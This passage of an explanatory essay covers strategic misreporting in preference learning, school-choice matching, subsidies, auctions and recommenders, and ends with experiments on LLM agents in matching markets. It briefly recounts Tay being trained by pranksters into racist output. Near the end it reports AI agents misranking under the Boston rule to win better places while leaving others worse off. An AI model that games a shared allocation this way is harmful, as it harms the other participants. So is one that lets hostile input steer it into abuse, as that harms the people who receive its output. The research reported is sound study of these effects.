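Their remedy is to learn from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. Suppose each of the five office workers has a private room in the morning and chooses its temperature. In the afternoon they share one room, which the system sets to the average of their morning choices. To get 24 degrees in the afternoon, the worker who wants 24 would have to spend the morning at 39. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from a person's ideal and the others are honest, this worker's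 best choice depends on how much the morning matters:

| Importance of the morning relative to the afternoon | Temperature chosen for the morning | Temperature in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.01 | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| 0.1 | 28.3 | 21.9 |
| 1 | 24.6 | 21.1 |

Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty becomes fully optimal under any rule if benefits come in whole numbers and the direct consequences matter enough. With whole numbers, a dishonest demonstration loses the person at least one point of direct benefit. If the robot's behaviour can be worth at most *M* points to anyone, lying is never worthwhile once direct consequences count more than *M* times as much as that behaviour. Temperatures can vary by tiny amounts, so the office worker never becomes completely honest, but even moderate consequences help. In a vote among three people with three options, a third of possible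 preferences gave someone a reason to lie. Making the direct consequences as important as the result cut that share to a ninth.

The researchers' example of the opposite situation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. They lost little by sending it extreme messages, whereas someone who watches a dull video to train a feed has to sit through it. Paid annotators are in a similar position to the pranksters, since they don't have to live with the answers they choose.

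Learning from several people is much easier if none of them looks ahead. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) study a service that suggests actions, such as routes for drivers, and sees whether people follow them. The paper measures the service's mistakes by how much people gain from ignoring its advice. If people respond only to their current incentives, their total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This guarantee doesn't cover drivers who ignore good advice today to get a better route tomorrow.

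### Steering a system against one's own habits

Even one user can have conflicting interests. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose considered judgment decides whether to start something but whose impulses decide how long it lasts. The algorithm tries to maximise the time the user spends.

In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. When the singer comes on, she listens for longer, so the algorithm has a reason to play more of the same. To change this, she has to refuse songs she would enjoy. Suppose a session of calm music is worth 10 points to her and a session of the singer 8. Refusing the singer once costs her 8 points, and each later session of calm music gains her 2. She therefore needs four later sessions to break even, or five counting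 the present one. In general, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead further than

$$\frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}}-r_{\text{singer}}}$$

where *r* is the benefit of each kind of music. If the singer were worth 9.5 points, she would have to look 20 sessions ahead. Shirali calls this minimum horizon the burden of alignment. A user who doesn't look that far ahead does best by accepting whatever the algorithm offers, so the algorithm ends up steering her. The formula applies when most other users give the algorithm a strong reason to play the singer. If enough users want calm music, she can get it without this sacrifice.

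A button that takes a little effort to click can reduce the burden, because she can use it to show that she doesn't want the singer and no longer has to refuse every such session. Suppose the singer usually holds her attention for twice as long as calm music and a click loses her 1 point. In Shirali's model, the horizon she needs then falls from 5 sessions to 3.5. These results are purely theoretical and assume that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm understands their strategies. In Mozilla's test of YouTube, the "Not interested" button did little, which suggests that the second assumption can fail.

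### Acting out a false profile

The effort needed to mislead a system can also protect it. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) considers a public authority that pays people to travel in less polluting ways. The authority offers more to people who need more persuasion, so someone who likes cycling may pretend to prefer driving. This is a form of the ratchet effect, because cyclists who show that they would cycle anyway get a smaller subsidy.

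Earlier research usually assumed that such a person could simply claim a false profile. In this model, the authority judges people by their trips, so the cyclist has to drive more often than they would like. The researchers compare the cost of doing this with the gain from better subsidies. They prove that the gain on trip *t* is at most

$$R\sqrt{\frac{(t-1)\,I}{2}}$$

Here *R* is the difference in benefit between the highest and lowest subsidies, and *I* measures how much a single trip reveals about which profile a person is following. The limit is lower when the profiles are harder to tell apart, because the authority then takes longer to be fooled by someone who is pretending. Slower classification makes the subsidies less well tailored, but it also gives people less reason to pretend.

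The guarantee doesn't last long, however. Suppose the cyclist would normally cycle on 80% of trips but pretends to be someone who cycles on 50%, and loses at least half of *R* per trip by pretending. The formula then rules out a gain only on the first three trips. After that, the cyclist may or may not gain by pretending.

Araldo and colleagues simulated a longer period using data about real journeys in London, with subsidies of 0, 10 or 90 pence for cycling. People who pretended lost more than they gained by it, so honest cyclists did better. When the simulated authority believed whatever profile people claimed, people gained by lying.

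The main weakness is the assumption that people keep up the same false profile. The bakery instead refused once, then bought at the lower price. A cyclist might likewise drive for a month to qualify for the highest subsidy, then cycle every day and collect it until the authority noticed. The researchers exclude such plans as too complex for real people, but this one is fairly simple.

### When looking ahead does harm

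How much harm gaming does depends on how far people look ahead, whether they share the system's aims and how quickly it reacts:

| Aims | How far the person looks ahead | How quickly the system reacts | Effect of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Hardly at all | Quickly | Mostly harmless, because lies cost something now and pay off later |
| Opposed | Far | Quickly | Harmful, because the person hides what the system is trying to learn |
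| Opposed | Some way, but a lie pays off only much later | Slowly | Nearly harmless, but the system learns late |
| Opposed | As far as the system does | At any speed | Harmful enough that the system may do better not to use what it learns |
| Shared | Far | Quickly | Useful, because the person teaches the system |
| Shared | Far | Slowly | Less useful, because teaching takes longer to pay off |

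Reacting quickly therefore helps when the system and the person share aims, and hurts when their aims conflict. Many services face both situations with the same customer. A music service and its listeners both want good recommendations, but they disagree about what a subscription should cost. If the service used the same record of behaviour for recommendations and pricing, listeners who looked ahead would have a reason to hide how much they enjoy the service. It could instead learn tastes immediately but keep that evidence out of its pricing, so that listeners could show what they like without being charged more.

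## Do people tell the truth once honesty is their best policy?

Boston and New York both replaced school-assignment rules that rewarded gaming with a strategyproof one. Evidence from these cities and from laboratory experiments shows that such a rule has had modest drawbacks, but that many people still misreport their preferences even though doing so can only hurt them.

### Two ways to assign school places

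Suppose three schools have one free place each, and three children have these preferences:

| Child | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Lake | Hill | Park |
| Nadia | Lake | Park | Hill |
| Sam | Hill | Lake | Park |

When two children want the same place, a lottery decides, and the lottery order is Nadia, Leo, Sam. The exception is Lake, which takes Sam first because he lives next door. This example is adapted from *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008).

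The old Boston rule considers all first choices before any second choices. If everyone is honest, Sam gets Hill, and Nadia beats Leo to Lake. Hill is now full, so Leo ends up at Park, his last choice. His parents can prevent this by ranking Hill first, because Leo then beats Sam in the lottery. Sam would have had first claim on Lake, but Nadia already has that place, so he goes to Park.

Deferred acceptance, the rule that replaced it, lets schools hold places only provisionally. With honest lists, it works like this:

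1. All three children apply to their first choice. Hill holds its place for Sam. Lake holds its place for Nadia and rejects Leo.
2. Leo applies to Hill. He is ahead of Sam in the lottery, so Hill holds its place for Leo and rejects Sam.
3. Sam applies to Lake, which holds its place for him and rejects Nadia.
4. Nadia applies to Park. Every child now has a place, so the places become final.

| | Leo | Nadia | Sam |
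|---|---|---|---|
| Boston rule, everyone honest | Park (third choice) | Lake (first) | Hill (first) |
| Boston rule, Leo ranks Hill first | Hill (second) | Lake (first) | Park (third) |
| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | Hill (second) | Park (second) | Lake (second) |

Leo no longer gains by ranking Hill first, because he gets Hill either way. If one school rejects a child, the child can still compete for the next on equal terms with children who ranked it first. Parents therefore lose nothing by ranking their favourite first, and no list can get their child a better place than an honest one.

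### Who lost under the old rule

Boston assigned more than 75,000 students under its old rule between 1999 and 2005. A parents' group of about 180 members met before each admissions round to swap advice, such as ranking a less popular school first. Other families didn't know these tricks. According to Pathak and Sönmez, nearly 20% of students ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second, and 27% of those students got none of the schools on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues show in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* that many students without a place could have gotten into a school on their list by ranking their choices differently.

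Pathak and Sönmez prove that strategic families in effect take priority over honest ones at every school the honest families didn't rank first. If the strategic families settle on the outcome that suits them best, each does at least as well under the old rule as under deferred acceptance. In the example, once Leo's parents misrank, he gets the same school under both rules. Nadia gets Lake only under the old rule, which leaves Sam worse off. This may explain why the leader of the parents' group asked the city not to change the rule.

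Honest families can still do better under the Boston rule. If Leo's parents are honest too, Sam gets Hill under the Boston rule and only Lake under deferred acceptance. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) prove in *Playing on a Level Field* that in large markets where schools give many students the same priority, many honest students can prefer the Boston rule and many strategic students can prefer deferred acceptance. The case against the Boston rule is therefore that a child's school can depend on how well the parents strategize, not that the rule hurts every honest family.

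### The price in New York

The example also shows a drawback of deferred acceptance. Leo has Hill and Sam has Lake, but each wants the other's school. A swap would give both their first choice and leave Nadia where she is. The only obstacle is that Nadia has a better lottery number than Leo at Lake.

If the district allowed such swaps, though, Nadia's parents could exploit them by ranking Hill second instead of last. Nadia would then push Leo out of Hill in the provisional rounds and swap Hill for Sam's place at Lake, her first choice. Leo would end up at Park.

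Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, prove that this problem is general. When one lottery breaks all ties, no strategyproof rule can leave every student at least as well off as deferred acceptance does and sometimes make someone better off. The three economists had helped New York redesign its high-school match in 2003–04, and they used students' lists to measure the loss:

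| What the city would have to give up | Students who could get a school they prefer, with nobody worse off |
|---|---|
| Strategyproofness | About 1,500 (1.9%) |
| Also the guarantee that no student loses a place to someone with lower priority | About 4,300 more (5.5%) |

The percentages imply a sample of roughly 79,000 students, so strategyproofness alone left about one student in fifty worse off. That loss is far smaller than the worst-case losses that theorists prove for AI training. In Boston, the losses from both guarantees were negligible. The second guarantee also had a practical purpose in New York, where some schools choose their own students. Under the old system, some schools had hidden places from the city to fill later with students they preferred.

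These figures assume that the submitted lists are families' true preferences. They also assume that families would submit the same lists under a rule they could game, so the figures show the most the city could have gained.

### People who misreport anyway

Israel has used a central match for graduate programmes in psychology since 2014. Some programmes offer the same course with and without funding, and applicants rank the two separately. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) found that applicants often rank the unfunded place higher. This can only lose them money, because under deferred acceptance, ranking the funded place first can't hurt their chances of admission. Comparing these rankings detects just one kind of misreport, and in an earlier paper Hassidim and colleagues warn that the true rate of misreporting may be much higher.

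Rees-Jones (2016) found in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that some American medical students also try, without success, to game the match that assigns them to hospitals. Right after the real match, researchers gave 1,714 medical students a similar task with money at stake, and 23% misreported their preferences.

In earlier laboratory experiments cited by Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, the share of participants who were honest under deferred acceptance ranged from 16% to more than 90%. Most of those participants were students, so Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents in and around Colchester, England. Groups of 18 competed for 18 places at seven invented schools. Each parent was assigned a ranking of the schools and earned £55 for getting the top one and £2 for getting the bottom one.

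The experiment also tested two rules that are designed to recover the losses from deferred acceptance but are not strategyproof. The efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance in effect allows swaps like Leo and Sam's. The rank-minimizing rule ignores schools' priorities and assigns students to schools that are, on average, as high as possible on their own lists.

| | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimizing |
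|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who ranked honestly | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Parents who hurt themselves by misreporting | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Parents who gained by misreporting | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Average place on true list, if all were honest | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
| Average place on true list, in practice | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |

Parents were no more honest under the strategyproof rule than under the others. But even swapping two schools at the bottom of the list counted as misreporting. Most misreports under deferred acceptance changed nothing, and only about one in six hurt the parent who made it. The last two rows suggest that a city might recover less than the New York figures imply. The efficiency-adjusted rule should have improved the average place by 0.28 but improved it by only 0.10, which could have been chance.

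Confusion about the procedure can't explain much of this, because 88% of the parents passed a quiz on how their rule worked. Many participants ranked schools lower because they seemed out of reach, or ranked popular ones higher. People with higher scores on a reasoning test were less honest, perhaps because they looked harder for a trick. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) mention another explanation in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, which is that people dislike getting less than they expected. Someone who ranks a favorite school first and doesn't get in may feel worse than someone who never listed it.

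### Does explaining the rule help?

Gonczarowski and colleagues tested whether better explanations make people more honest. Each of 542 participants competed with three computerized players for four prizes, over ten rounds with real money. Beforehand, they each received one of five explanations, none of which advised them how to rank the prizes. Later they answered 18 questions about whether honesty could ever hurt them.

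| What participants learned | Score on the questions | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the rule | 54% | 48% |
| How deferred acceptance works, step by step | 56% | 56% |
| The same rule, starting from a menu of available prizes | 58% | 50% |
| A plain-language textbook definition of strategyproofness | 62% | 53% |
| Only that others' reports set the menu and you get your favourite from it | 71% | 59% |

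Of the people taught the standard steps of the procedure, 76% could calculate a result without help on their first attempt, but the teaching hardly improved their understanding of why honesty is safe. The last explanation improved that understanding more by leaving the procedure out. It relies on the same idea as the smart speaker example, in which Tom's own ranking couldn't change his menu.

Participants' behaviour changed much less than their understanding. Most participants who answered more than about 75–80% of the questions correctly ranked honestly in 80–100% of rounds, while those who scored lower did so in about half. Even with the best explanation, many people scored below that level. Those who understood may also have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that understanding made them honest.

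### Obviously strategyproof rules

Another approach is to choose a rule that makes it easier for people to see that honesty is safe. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard than strategyproofness, called obvious strategyproofness. A rule meets this standard if, whenever a person could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026, *Engineering Simplicity*).

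Suppose the highest bidder in an auction wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a lamp is worth 40 euros to you, bidding 40 is your best choice whatever the others do. This is hard to see, because an honest bid might gain you nothing, while a bid of 50 might win the lamp for one euro. To see that the higher bid never helps, you have to compare the two bids against each possible highest rival bid. They lead to different results only if that rival bid is between 40 and 50, and then bidding 50 means paying more than the lamp is worth to you.

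Now suppose the price starts at zero and rises until only one bidder is left. When it reaches 30, leaving gains you nothing, while staying until 40 might gain you something and can't lose you money. Once it passes 40, staying can't gain you anything. You can see this without thinking about the other bidders. You also don't need to trust the auctioneer as much. If you submit a sealed bid of 40, a dishonest auctioneer could invent a rival bid of 39 to make you pay more, but if you win the rising auction at 25, nobody learns how much more you would have paid.

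People bid more honestly in auctions with a rising price than in sealed auctions. In Li's experiment, about 50% of participants bid honestly in the sealed version and about 40% bid too much, according to Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. They estimate from published results that bids miss the honest amount by an average of 9.3% in sealed auctions, 5.8% with a rising price, and 3.5% if bidders can also see when rivals leave. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures because the estimates rely only on summary statistics.

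However, obvious strategyproofness may not be the main reason. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses an experiment in which some people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising price determine the winner. This auction isn't obviously strategyproof, yet it achieved about half of the improvement. Letting people decide when to leave, which makes the rule obviously strategyproof, added only another 12%, and that could have been chance. Much of the benefit may come from showing people how their bid works, which a designer can do without changing the rule.

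The stricter standard also excludes useful rules, such as deferred acceptance, which doesn't meet it in general. Leo might end up at Park if his parents are honest and at Hill if they rank Hill first, so comparing those two results doesn't show them that honesty is safe. Zhu and colleagues note that an obviously strategyproof version exists when schools' priorities fit together in a certain way, for example if every school puts the same two students ahead of the same other two.

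A district could instead let children choose in lottery order from the remaining places, which is obviously strategyproof. But it would have to give up the priority for children who live nearby. Nadia would take Lake, Leo would take Hill, and Sam would get Park, the same assignment as when Leo's parents gamed the Boston rule.

### Guarantees that people can't check

School districts can encourage honesty by publishing the rule, keeping it for years and explaining it to parents before they use it. Recommenders and AI training methods, by contrast, change often, and outsiders rarely know the details. If a developer made one strategyproof, users would have to trust the developer's claim, and many would probably behave as before. People act on what they believe about a system, as participants in the music-player experiment did when they heard that likes mattered.

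A strategyproof rule still protects honest people when others don't trust it. It can also make mistakes less harmful. For example, an exaggerated entry doesn't move a thermostat set to the median of everyone's entries. But the record of entries is still wrong, and many preference learners reuse such records. If a school district used parents' lists to decide which schools to expand, it would underestimate demand for the schools that parents had moved down because they thought their children had no chance of getting in.

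The menu experiment suggests that developers should tell people why honesty is safe instead of how the whole system works. But the explanation has to stay true after every update, because people who discover one false assurance may not believe the next.

### Letting an AI agent report

People who don't trust themselves to rank schools or bid well could have an AI agent do it for them. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in simulated markets with five applicants and five places. Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which made gaming as easy as possible. The table compares the agents' honesty rates with results from earlier experiments on people.

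| Rule | Strategyproof? | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |

The agents were also good at misreporting when it helped them. Under the Boston rule they often misranked, and those that did tended to get better places, leaving others with worse ones. If some families used such agents and others ranked honestly on their own, the old Boston problem would probably get worse.

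The agents' misreports often left them worse off under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Gemini was honest only 70–90% of the time under top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule in which students in effect trade their priorities at different schools. GPT-5.2 was less honest when the same task involved jobs instead of schools.

The agents sometimes named a rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although their instructions included neither, so they may have been honest partly because they had read about these rules in training. That knowledge wouldn't help them with a company's private, frequently changing algorithm.

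For weaker models, a short explanation can make up for much of this. Zhu and colleagues chose older models because they still made mistakes. Under deferred acceptance, these models put an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. When the instructions added that a rejection only sends an applicant on to the next choice, the figure fell to 0.2%. In sealed auctions for items worth up to $49, the models bid an average of $2.67 too little, compared with about $0.50 when the price rose step by step. Asking them to think about what their rivals would do made their bids worse. Newer models were already close to honest and had little to gain. Shah and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons before answering, bid almost exactly what an item was worth to it.

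A model's explanation of its choice is a poor check on whether it understood the rule. In the auctions, Zhu and colleagues found that the instructions that improved bids didn't make the models any more likely to explain why honesty was safe.

In all these experiments, the researchers specified the agents' preferences exactly. A real agent would have to learn preferences from the person it works for, so it would be a preference learner too. Parents who believe ranking a popular school first is risky might give their agent the same distorted list they would have given the district, and the agent would submit it unchanged.
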